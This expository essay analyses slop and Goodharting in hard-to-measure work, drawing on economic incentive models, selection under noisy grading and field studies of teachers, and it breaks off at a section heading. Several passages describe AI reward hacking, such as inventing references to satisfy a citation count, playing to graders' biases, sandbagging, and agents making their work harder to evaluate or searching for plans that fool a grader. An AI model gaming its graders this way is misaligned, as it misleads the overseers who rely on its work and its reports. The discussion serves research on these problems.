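# Slop and Goodharting: what happens when hard-to-measure work goes ungraded or is graded by a proxy

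## The choice between no grade and a flawed grade

Slop and Goodharting are two ways work goes wrong when its quality is hard to measure. Slop is low-quality work that passes at a glance. Goodharting, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, means raising a measurable stand-in for quality without improving the quality itself, or even while lowering it. People who commission hard-to-measure work risk slop if they leave it ungraded, because the worker has no outside reason to take care. If they grade it by a stand-in, they risk Goodharting, because the worker has a reason to improve the stand-in. Economists and management scholars have written about the problem since at least the 1970s. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because developers train language models on scores, and much of what people want from the models, such as research judgement or strategic advice, has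 no good score.

### One literature review, three ways of paying for it

Suppose a small foundation wants to know whether banning phones in schools improves exam results, and pays an outside author to review the research. A good review would find the studies that matter, discount the badly designed ones and reach the conclusion that the rest support. The foundation can't easily tell whether its review is good, because somebody would have to repeat much of the search and reread the main studies, which is the work it paid to avoid.

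The foundation might pay a flat fee on delivery, so the author earns the same for any document that looks like a review. A careless author spends an afternoon lightly rewording the abstracts of the first dozen search results and adds a closing line about the need for more research. A shrewd author hands in much the same thing because extra hours earn nothing. Someone who cares about the question may still write an excellent review, because the contract gives them no incentive to aim for anything else. Under a flat fee, the result depends almost entirely on who the author is and whether they hope to be hired again, which is in effect a delayed grade.

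If the fee instead rises with the page count and the number of citations, the careless author pads the review, and perhaps reads a little more than before to find references. The shrewd author copies sixty references from older reviews without opening them, quotes at length and leaves nothing out. Leaving nothing out does the most damage. The most useful finding in such a review could well be that only four of the sixty studies had a design that could answer the question, but an author who therefore cuts the other fifty-six also cuts their own pay. Conscientious authors face the same penalty, so this contract can get a worse review out of them than the flat fee would.

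Or the foundation could send the review to an expert in education research, who reads for ten minutes and decides whether the author gets the full fee. This is a much better test than counting citations, because the expert will notice a missing landmark study or a misused statistical term, and a careless author will probably fail. A shrewd author studies the expert, then polishes the summary, cites the expert's own papers on page two, and writes a conclusion close to what the expert has already said in public. The conclusion depends on a doubtful number in a table on page nineteen, which the expert won't get to in ten minutes. The foundation may well get a better review than it would have with the flat fee or the citation count, but the remaining faults will be the hardest to find.

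The example can't show which contract is best. A crude grade may raise the careless author's work to some minimum while making the conscientious author's work worse. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of each there are and how far the grade departs from quality. Economists formalize this trade-off in the multitask model, in which a worker divides effort among activities that the employer can measure more or less well.

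### Terms

The phone-ban review is a *hard-to-measure task* because nobody can judge its quality both reliably and with little effort on the day the author hands it in. *Grading* means giving work a score that has consequences for its maker, such as pay or selection. Length, citation count and the expert's ten-minute impression are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the quality the foundation wants.

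A *fuzzy* task lacks clear evaluation criteria, so competent judges may disagree about the result even after examining it carefully. Its opposite is a *crisp* task, such as making a program pass a fixed set of tests. Writers on AI define "fuzzy" differently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research to AI systems, includes in its definition the claim that human judgement of such tasks is systematically flawed, and bases an argument about undetected errors on that claim. The essay *Benchmarking Real Work* uses a looser definition, in which a task is fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear.

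Those are different problems. Two experts may disagree about how much weight the phone-ban review should give to one large but flawed study, and they may still disagree however much checking they do. Whether the author opened all sixty papers has a definite answer, but it is expensive to get. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares lumping such cases together as "hard to verify" to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of that essay expected AI systems to take over the expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than the others. That seems a reasonable guess, since paying for more checking can improve the grade when cost is the only obstacle, but may help very little when the goal itself is unclear.

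Fuzzy tasks also tend to be left out of benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare AI systems, because they take a lot of effort to grade. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that scores on long tasks may therefore overstate what the systems can do in ordinary long projects, which are fuzzier than the tests.

Suppose the foundation gives its commission to a language model. Developers improve such models partly by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a *verifier* scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier can be a program that counts citations, another language model or a person. For open-ended work, developers may supply a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria (two points, say, for discussing at least three randomised trials). *Reward hacking*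 is Goodharting by an AI system, which gets a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model might invent references when the verifier only counts them.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to use the ability it has on a given task, by prompting, tools or training. A model may write a poor review because it can't write a better one, or because the request failed to bring out its ability. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects elicitation with checking through a hypothesis he calls "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. He also separates verifying an output from verifying the process behind it. The foundation could try to verify the process by asking for the author's search log and reading notes, but it would then be grading the notes, which a shrewd author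 can make look good even if the process was poor.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a paper on monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in a footnote in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the spread of audit procedures through British universities.

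The two statements are close but not equivalent. Goodhart's concerns a correlation that policymakers observe and then rely on, and it doesn't require anyone to game the measure. Universities under audit, however, know what the auditors count. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant also quote, is closer to the universities' situation. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

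Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four mechanisms, all of which can occur in the phone-ban review. In their simplest model, the measured score M equals the true goal G plus random noise. If the foundation commissions a hundred reviews and keeps the one the expert scores highest, that review is probably good, but noise probably also raised its score, so on average its real quality will be lower than its score. They call this effect *regressional* Goodhart, and it occurs with every inexact measure.

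*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal. Among reviews of ordinary length, the longer ones may well be more thorough, but that is little reason to expect the same of a four-hundred-page review. *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure directly. Wide reading produces both good reviews and long reference lists, so the two go together until the foundation demands longer lists, which authors can supply without any reading. *Adversarial* Goodhart is the only kind in which somebody with other aims knowingly exploits the measure, like the author who puts the expert's papers on page two.

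A language model can learn to Goodhart a grade without intending to game it. RL reinforces whichever attempts scored well, including those that scored well through luck or superficial appeal, so over many rounds the model's outputs can become more superficially appealing.

### Two uses of "slop"

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that the word "slop" has no agreed definition, even for text. They interviewed experts in language processing, writing and philosophy to build a list of its features, then had annotators mark passages. Judgments of whether a passage was slop were somewhat subjective, but they correlated with more basic qualities such as coherence and relevance. For the choice between no grade and a flawed one, where slop comes from matters more than what it looks like, and on this point people use the word in two ways that they don't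 always distinguish.

"Slop" can mean work that nobody had a reason to do well, like the review written for a flat fee. It can also mean work that is subtly bad because a selection process favoured whatever pleased a fallible judge, like the review written for the ten-minute reader.

Both uses occur in the online forum debate about automated alignment research. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and many AI companies plan to hand much of it to AI systems. One participant doubted that a capable system could produce slop without knowing it. They admitted that they might write slop themselves if someone paid by the word and shredded the pages unread, but said that they would know they were doing it. This is roughly a case of neglect, though payment by the word is a small grade on length. The reply was that a language model can produce weak research without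 shirking. A model that has only learned to predict text will, after some prompts, write what a mediocre researcher would have written, without ever considering anything better.

Critics of the companies' plan tend to use "slop" in the other sense, for work whose faults a reader can hardly tell from quality. One of them found language models little help with mathematics and unusual algorithms, because the output looked right and finding the mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. The proposed explanation is that human evaluators have predictable biases, so an output that plays to those biases will sometimes outscore a better one, and RL then makes such outputs more common.

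Slop from an easily pleased grader is thus already a product of Goodharting, so the two categories overlap. The remedy still depends on the cause. If nobody graded the work, almost any attentive reading should help. If a weak grader shaped the work, more training against the same grader will make it more pleasing and quite possibly worse. One document can have both problems. An author who expects an expert to read for ten minutes will polish the first three pages and neglect the appendix, which no one will open. If someone later finds an error on page nineteen, they can't tell from the error alone whether the author hid it there or never checked.

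### Kerr, Christiano and Leike

The management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" in 1975. The updated 1995 version starts from the claim that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, "or at least pretend to", often neglecting nearly everything else. One of Kerr's examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publication. Teaching suffers because it goes ungraded, and research is distorted because professors put their effort into whatever raises its grade.

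Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed that this was folly in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. The foundation might pay for punctual delivery and hope for care, knowing that the two conflict, because a late review is useless to it. This argument is more convincing when workers have another reason to pursue B, such as professional norms, than when they have no attachment to it.

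In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied this worry to machine learning. He argued in the first part of the essay that machine learning will improve people's ability to pursue goals they can measure much more than goals they can't, so society will drift towards measurable goals, such as lowering reported crime instead of actual crime. In the discussion below the essay, he imagined systems that do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine by the time things had gone badly wrong.

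*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues against this with a historical case. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds Dantzig gave up and ate sensibly. On this view, people with a powerful new optimiser notice when the proxy fails and stop. But Dantzig needed no expertise to see that the vinegar was absurd, and the foundation has no such test for its review. The case is good evidence that people catch gross failures of a proxy, but weak evidence that they catch the less obvious failures in hard-to-measure work.

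Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the same gap in terms of crisp and fuzzy tasks. He wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check) focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to add. If he is right, the tasks that are easy to label may not be representative of the ones that matter.

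Leike is still hopeful. He suggests that in some areas researchers could write a careful rubric, optimise against it, and refine it until it became hard to hack. This approach assumes that a flawed grade, repeatedly improved, is better than no grade. A reader of the essay objected that fuzzy judgement isn't confined to separate tasks that a rubric could grade. A model writing a new codebase also decides what to plot and which patterns to flag, and it isn't practical to double-check all of those decisions.

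AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, may differ from Kerr's employees because an employee's standards form largely outside the job, while RL uses grades to shape an agent's habits. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research mainly blames the grading of hard-to-check tasks for the faults he finds in current systems. There is also no guarantee that an ungraded agent will fall back on conscientious work, which the foundation could at least hope for from an author it knew.

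## What formal models of incentives and selection predict

In the standard economic model of hard-to-measure work, the value of a grade depends on how much care the worker would take without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the model, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, partly to explain fixed wages. In older theory, an employer (the *principal*) ties pay to results so that a worker (the *agent*) tries harder, but must weigh this against risk, because results depend partly on luck and agents who dislike risk want to be compensated for it. This implies that employers should use performance pay wherever they can measure results well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that employment contracts often specify a fixed wage instead, which was a puzzle for the theory.

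In their model, an agent privately decides how much effort to put into each of two or more tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of some tasks and nothing of the others, and pays a salary plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Effort is burdensome to the agent, and the burden of working on one task can depend on how much work the agent is already putting into another. The agent will also do some work without a bonus, since most people prefer a moderate amount of work to none. Much of the case for fixed wages depends on this last assumption.

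### Effort that moves between tasks

An author who spends the afternoon collecting references has less energy left to check whether the studies are good. Economists call two tasks substitutes in the agent's cost of effort when doing more of one makes the other more burdensome. A bonus on the measured task then pulls effort out of the unmeasured one, even though the unmeasured task is as valuable as before. Since the employer can't reward the unmeasured task directly, the main way left to encourage it is to reward the measured one less.

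With one measured task and one wholly unmeasured task, the bonus rate that maximises the joint gain of employer and agent is

r = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much doing one task adds to the burden of the other. σ² is the noise in the measure, and ρ is the agent's risk aversion.

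The denominator contains the older theory, in which noise and risk aversion shrink the bonus. The new part is in the numerator, which subtracts the value of the unmeasured effort the employer loses, because the agent withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units of it for each extra unit of measured effort. If this loss equals the gain from the measured effort, the best bonus is zero, even with a perfectly accurate measure and an agent who doesn't mind risk. If the loss is larger, the employer would ideally pay the agent to do less of the measured task. If the tasks don't compete at all, C₁₂ is zero and there is no loss to subtract.

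Prendergast (1999) drew from the model the testable prediction that employers will tend not to use explicit pay for performance in jobs where workers have a lot of room to shift effort between activities. Trials that paid teachers for their pupils' test scores are the best-known test of the mechanism itself.

### A light grade and a heavy one

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. An agent chooses effort a, which somebody measures, and effort b, which nobody does. The agent maximises

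ra + m(a+b) − ½(a²+b²) − ½ab

where r is the reward per unit of a, and m is the agent's own care for the work, which applies to both kinds of effort. The term ½ab makes the two kinds of effort compete. The output is worth ab, so a review with plenty of references and no judgement is worthless, as is one with excellent judgement about no studies. With m = 1 the agent chooses as follows:

| Reward r | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Output ab |
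|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Light grading produces more value than no grading, because at first the extra measured effort is worth more than the judgement it displaces. The gain is gone by r = 0.5, and at r = 1 the agent works hardest but produces nothing of value. In general, output peaks when r is a quarter of m, so a more conscientious agent can be graded more heavily before output starts to fall.

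If m is zero, the agent does nothing without a reward. With a reward it puts all its effort into a, so b stays at zero (assuming effort can't be negative) and output is zero at every r. So in this example the grade only works on agents with some care of their own, by amplifying the effort they would have made without it.

These conclusions depend on the set-up. Without the competition term ½ab, the agent chooses a = r + m and b = m, so a heavier grade always raises output as long as m is above zero. If output is instead worth a + b, so that either kind of effort is useful alone, a grade gets some useful work out of even the careless agent, and a heavy grade does more good than a light one. The danger of a heavy grade therefore depends partly on whether the measured part of the job has any value without the unmeasured part. Tidy formatting has very little value in a research review whose conclusion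 is wrong, but a data-entry clerk who works fast is useful even without ever improving the system.

The light grade's advantage is also fragile. It raises output from 0.44 to 0.50, about an eighth, if m stays at 1. If being graded makes the agent care less, so that m falls to about 0.94, the whole gain disappears.

### A distorted measure

In the example the measure omits something valuable. A measure can also reward something worthless, such as copying references from older reviews, and that is usually a bigger problem. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on anything other than the principal's real objective generally fails to produce ideal effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described performance measures by their risk and distortion. Risk is how much the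 measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control, and distortion is how far it encourages a different mix of activities from the one the principal wants.

In a simple model, distortion is the angle θ between two vectors, one listing how much each activity adds to real value and the other how much each adds to the measure. If value is additive, effort costs are quadratic, the tasks don't compete, and the agent is risk-neutral with no intrinsic motivation, then the best contract achieves a share cos²θ of the possible gain.

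If two activities are equally valuable but the measure registers only the first, the angle between the measure and true value is 45 degrees, and the employer can get half of the possible gain. If workers can also pad their output, which is worth nothing but raises the measure twice as fast as the first activity, the angle grows to about 72 degrees and the achievable share falls to a tenth. The best bonus rate falls to a fifth of what it was, because a strong bonus would mostly encourage padding.

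A grade can be accurate and still distort what authors work on. Anyone can count the citations in the phone-ban review exactly, but an author can raise the count without doing useful work. The expert's ten-minute impression varies with mood and attention, but earning a high mark from the expert may take much more useful work. It is easy to choose a grade for its accuracy alone, and someone who checks only whether two graders agree will prefer the citation count.

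In models like Baker's, it is worth tying a small bonus to even a badly distorted measure, because the agent does nothing without one. Holmström and Milgrom can recommend no bonus because their agent already does some useful work that a bonus could displace. Much of the disagreement about grading hard-to-measure work probably arises because people assume different agents.

### Picking the best-looking of many

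A grade can also help without changing anyone's effort if it is used to choose among finished pieces. This matters for language models because generating a thousand drafts costs much less than commissioning a thousand human reviews.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, while the causal variant requires an intervention and the adversarial variant requires another party with different aims. In the regressional variant, high scores partly reflect lucky errors, but selecting the top-scored draft can still improve quality greatly. Suppose that quality and the grader's error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, so that half of the variance in scores is noise. A draft picked at random has an expected quality of 0. The top-scored of 10 drafts has an expected quality of 1.09 standard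 deviations, and the top-scored of 1,000 has 2.29, which is better than roughly 99 per cent of drafts. With a perfect grader, these figures would be 1.54 and 3.24. The gain with the noisy grader is about 71 per cent of the gain with a perfect one, however many drafts there are.

Choosing the draft with the highest score helps even when the grader is very unreliable. If nine-tenths of the variation in scores is noise, the best-scored of 1,000 drafts is still about one standard deviation better than average. But the winning score is usually too high. If noise and quality vary equally, the top draft of 1,000 scores on average 4.58 standard deviations of quality above the mean, twice its real quality.

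### When the errors have heavy tails

All of this assumes a bell curve. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* covers other kinds of error. It writes the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and works out the expected quality when the score is above a very high threshold.

The tails of a normal distribution thin out extremely fast. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 per cent are also more than five above it. A huge score therefore most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X together, and stronger selection keeps raising both. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much less rare, and even more extreme values are only slightly less likely. A huge score then most likely comes from one enormous component and one ordinary one. If X has the heavier tail, the enormous component is nearly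 always the error.

The essay states this as two results. If X is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and its tail is heavier than V's by more than a linear factor, then as the threshold rises, expected V falls back to its average over all drafts, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the tail of X is lighter than an exponential, expected V keeps rising without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling. Two graders can therefore perform alike on everyday work and give opposite results under strong selection.

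In another invented example, a grader sees quality perfectly 99 times in 100. The hundredth time, the grader adds a bonus unrelated to quality, anywhere between ten and a million points. (A true heavy tail has no upper limit, but a million is high enough to show the effect.) Picking the top-scoring of 10 drafts gives an expected quality of 1.39, which beats the noisy bell-curve grader. Picking from about 25 gives 1.53. Picking from 100 gives only 0.92, because the grader has more likely than not added at least one bonus, and a draft with a bonus wins. Picking from 1,000 gives practically zero. Testing this grader on only a handful of drafts would not reveal the collapse.

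A reader of the essay suggested averaging many independent evaluations to make extreme errors rarer. In the example, taking the middle score of three graters works well because a bad draft can win only if two graders blunder on it, and the expected quality from 1,000 drafts recovers to about 2.4. But this only works if the graders blunder independently. Three experts who all admire confident prose will be wrong about the same drafts, and the reader doubted that people or models are ever independent in this way.

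Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to real training. One is that optimisation works like picking from a fixed pool, whereas RL changes the model that produces the drafts. The other is that error is independent of quality. More ambitious plans are likely to have more variable value and to be harder to judge, which breaks independence. In some areas, though, the best work is easier to check, as with a formal mathematical proof. Independence also makes the word "catastrophic" a little misleading, because as long as it holds, selection never does worse than random choice on average. Selection can do worse than random only if error and quality are related, and the essay includes an exercise to construct such a case with a grader who is unbiased at every level of quality.

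### Is proxy failure inevitable?

Some theorists make the stronger claim that optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In the best-known version, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) model the world as a set of features that people value, each with a lowest possible level, and a constraint on how much of everything is achievable at once. The proxy includes only some of the features. They prove that if an optimiser approaches the highest achievable proxy score and settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level.

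The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum in the final state, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the score, so the final state could not have been the best one. This is effort substitution again, except that there is no conscientious agent to resist it.

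Pushing some features to their minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, since gains in other features might outweigh the loss. To show when they won't, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires the achievable states above any given level of true value to form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on features are ignored. They then prove that, under this condition, true value eventually falls below any chosen level if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough.

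In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and the achievable states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best achievable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero.

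Whether that is a failure depends on the starting point. The world is much worse if it started at x = y = 3, a total of 6, but slightly better if it started at x = y = 2, a total of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases. The floor at zero stopped the damage, and the theorem guarantees harm only when floors are low enough. The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a limit to how bad things can get, and in Neth's view proxies can clearly fail even when such a limit exists.

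Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best achievable state keeps some feature the proxy omits above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

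Neth's conditions are more plausible, but Actual Balance also comes quite close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already guarantees that the omitted feature falls to its minimum, so the condition only has to add that this outcome is worse than the present one. That assumption is useful because it identifies the fact to check in a given case. Grading by a proxy threatens work that is currently decent for reasons nobody measures. If the careless author's flat-fee review already contains no judgement, a grade can't reduce it further, and paying for references may at least produce some.

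The assumption that every improvement in a feature uses up limited resources is more doubtful. Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that, on its natural reading, the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rules out efficiency gains. For example, someone who moves from sleeping on the floor back to their bed improves nearly everything at once. The proof does need the assumption, because the optimiser must gain something by cutting the omitted feature. If reading the studies properly is the quickest way to find good references, an author who reads less won't have more references, so grading the references doesn't encourage less reading. The theorem covers the cases in which quality and score trade off against each other all the way to the limit.

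The result also concerns only the limit. It doesn't establish how far an optimiser gets before true value starts to fall, and early optimisation may do a lot of good. Neth therefore considers stopping as soon as things get worse and then building a better proxy. This advice resembles the light grade in the earlier example, and it needs somebody who can tell whether true value is rising or falling. That may sometimes be possible in public policy, but nobody has this information for a task whose quality can't be judged at delivery. Neth acknowledges that the direction of true value is hard to know.

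### The argument from finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and make the strongest claim that reward hacking is inevitable. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that any evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its effort is finite. They think no alignment researcher could deny these assumptions, and they conclude from them that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the dimensions its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method.

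In their model, the agent gives an unevaluated dimension the weight (1−λ)w, where w is its true importance and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives behaviour. An evaluated dimension gets (1−λ)w + λr, where r is the weight the evaluation puts on it. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort according to these weights, so the extra term shifts effort away from the unevaluated dimensions.

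The set-up makes distortion inevitable, but the size of the loss depends on the parameters. Suppose two dimensions are equally important (w = 1), one of them is evaluated with r = 0.8, λ is one half, and quality is the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. The agent's split is about 76–24, and total quality is less than 4 per cent below the ideal, a result most employers would be very happy with. If r is 5 instead, the loss is about 19 per cent.

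According to one of the paper's corollaries, an agent will put too little effort into an evaluated dimension whenever r is below w. With the same numbers, r is below w but the agent puts in too much effort, because under a fixed budget the weight on a dimension matters only relative to the weights on the others. The paper proposes using the formula to predict, before deployment, which qualities a model will overdo, but the formula would need at least this correction first.

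The fixed budget is a bigger problem for using this model to choose between grading and not grading. As r shrinks towards zero, the evaluation disappears, the agent's weights become proportional to the true ones, and its split returns to the ideal 50–50. In this model an ungraded agent does perfect work, because it always spends its entire budget and has only the principal's aims to spend it on. Because the model assumes that the agent never neglects its work, the theorem compares a flawed grade with an ideal and can't show that a flawed grade is worse than none.

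Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single overall judgement could cover every dimension at once. They reply that one number gives feedback on only one dimension and leaves the rest of the quality space uncontrolled. But an overall score that weighted every dimension correctly would rise and fall with true value, so it would lead the agent to the ideal split without separate feedback on each dimension. Their proof covers evaluations that measure some dimensions and omit others, which is narrower than their assumption about evaluation in general. Real overall scores surely aren't weighted correctly, but experiments would have to measure how wrong they are.

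Wang and Huang also argue that if an agent has T tools and each pair can interact, the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of T, while the effort spent on evaluation probably grows more slowly. Suppose that every pair interacts and evaluators can check five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools they cover 50 of 55 dimensions, but with 100 tools they cover only 500 of 5,050. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether quality falls on dimensions that nobody evaluates. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start making their work harder to evaluate, so that past some point more capability makes the results worse. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

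### Does a graded system aim at the grade?

The incentive models treat the agent as if it chose whatever raises its reward. This is often a fair description of an employee on a bonus, but Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that it is a poor default for systems trained by RL. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his central claim, that "reward is not the trained agent's optimization target", and agrees with it, though it prefers a narrower wording.

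Turner argues that training strengthens the computations that led to reward. If a robot receives reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the reward grow stronger only if the robot was having them and they contributed. The robot may therefore end up with rubbish-collecting habits and no interest in reward itself. Training does select for reward, but it selects equally for everything that went along with reward, so this doesn't show that the robot will want reward. Evolution likewise selected people for reproductive fitness, but most people want other things.

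Turner concluded from this that a design used in some proposals for safe AI is a mistake. These proposals pair an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which evaluates them, and motivate the actor to get the highest possible evaluation. Turner calls this grader-optimisation. It gives the actor a reason to search for plans that fool the grader, and a capable actor will be good at searching for them. He compares a child who cares about being *judged* hard-working by their mother with one who cares about working hard. Only the first gains anything by deceiving her. Turner doesn't object to grades during training, which might well produce an AI like the second child.

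One reply is that the second child can go wrong too. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds may reward the wrong plans and produce a system that values the pictures themselves. The error is then part of the system's values, and a capable system will pursue those values just as hard. Turner answered that values needn't be perfect to give good results, whereas a grader facing an actor that searches for its errors must withstand every plan the actor can find. The two sides never settled how large an error in the values would be tolerable.

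Another critic disputed the premise, pointing out that simple RL can produce a system that pursues reward even if nothing in the training algorithm plans ahead. Suppose a network with memory is trained to choose between two levers. It can see its past rewards, and the lever that gives reward changes from time to time. After training, with no further changes to the network, it will respond to a swap by trying the old lever a few times, getting nothing and moving to the other one, so it has learned to follow the reward. Turner has since conceded part of the point for language models. They have already read about rewards and graders before RL begins, so they can reason about the grade from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He still regards most of the reward hacking seen so far as finding unintended solutions to tasks rather than wanting reward for its own sake.

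The results on noisy selection hold on either side of this dispute, because selecting for high scores favors lucky errors whether or not anybody aimed at them. The dispute does change the forecast for ungraded work. A model that pads out of habit will pad even a memo that no one will score, while a model that pursues the grade has reason to pad only when it expects one, and may do very little when it doesn't. In the two-effort example, the agent had its care m before anyone offered a reward. A language model's m comes partly from earlier grading, and training may have attached it to the wrong kind of effort.

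## Field studies of human workers

The two-effort example assumed that the agent brings some care of its own to the work. Field studies can measure how much care people take. Many of the most informative ones come from schools, because good teaching is hard to measure, exam scores are an obvious proxy for it, and researchers can assign pay schemes to schools at random.

### Work that nobody grades

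In rural Kenya in the late 1990s, teachers' pay and promotion depended mostly on their education and years of service. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports that observers on unannounced visits found teachers missing from school about 20 per cent of the time and from their classrooms 27 per cent of the time. Many of those at school were drinking tea in the staff room during lessons. Headmasters could have complained, but they had little to gain and would have had to deal with an aggrieved teacher and a powerful union.

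Absence was worse in the villages around Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the charity Seva Mandir ran about 150 informal schools. Each school had only one teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher was absent. Teachers earned a flat salary of 1,000 rupees a month. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, reported an absence rate of 44 per cent in August 2003. Seva Mandir berated frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them, but it fired nobody during the study. In schools that kept the flat salary, absence averaged 42 per cent over the next 30 months. Almost a quarter of those teachers were absent for more than half of the surprise checks, yet they received the same salary as the rest.

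People can also put little effort into a task they have sat down to do. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave a 25-question, 25-minute maths test to 447 American and 280 Shanghai tenth-graders. The questions came from past rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that has no consequences for the students who take it. Just before the test, the experimenters handed about half the students $25 (or a local equivalent) and told them they would lose a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. Nobody had time to prepare, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

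The American students' scores rose by about one and a half questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) In Shanghai the estimated gain was a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. The unpaid Americans answered nearly all the early questions but left more and more blanks in the second half, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Payment raised their response rate in the second half by about ten percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions they got right, so they weren't just guessing more.

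The money barely raised the scores of American students who were likely to do very badly. They attempted more questions but got few more right, presumably because they didn't know the material. In both countries, boys gained more than girls. In Shanghai, boys improved by an estimated 1.1 questions while girls hardly changed, so some students there may also try less hard when they aren't paid.

Gneezy and colleagues calculated that if American students had tried as hard on the real PISA as the paid students did in the experiment, the United States would have risen from 36th place in mathematics to about 19th. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed with the inference that unpaid tests distort international comparisons. The ranking estimate is weaker than the experimental result because it extrapolates from two American schools and assumes that only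 the Americans are paid. If students in the school systems that the United States would have overtaken would also have tried harder for money, it would have climbed less. The contrast between the American and Shanghai samples is better supported, and the journal version by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) reports it again with four Shanghai schools instead of three.

### Prizes for exam results

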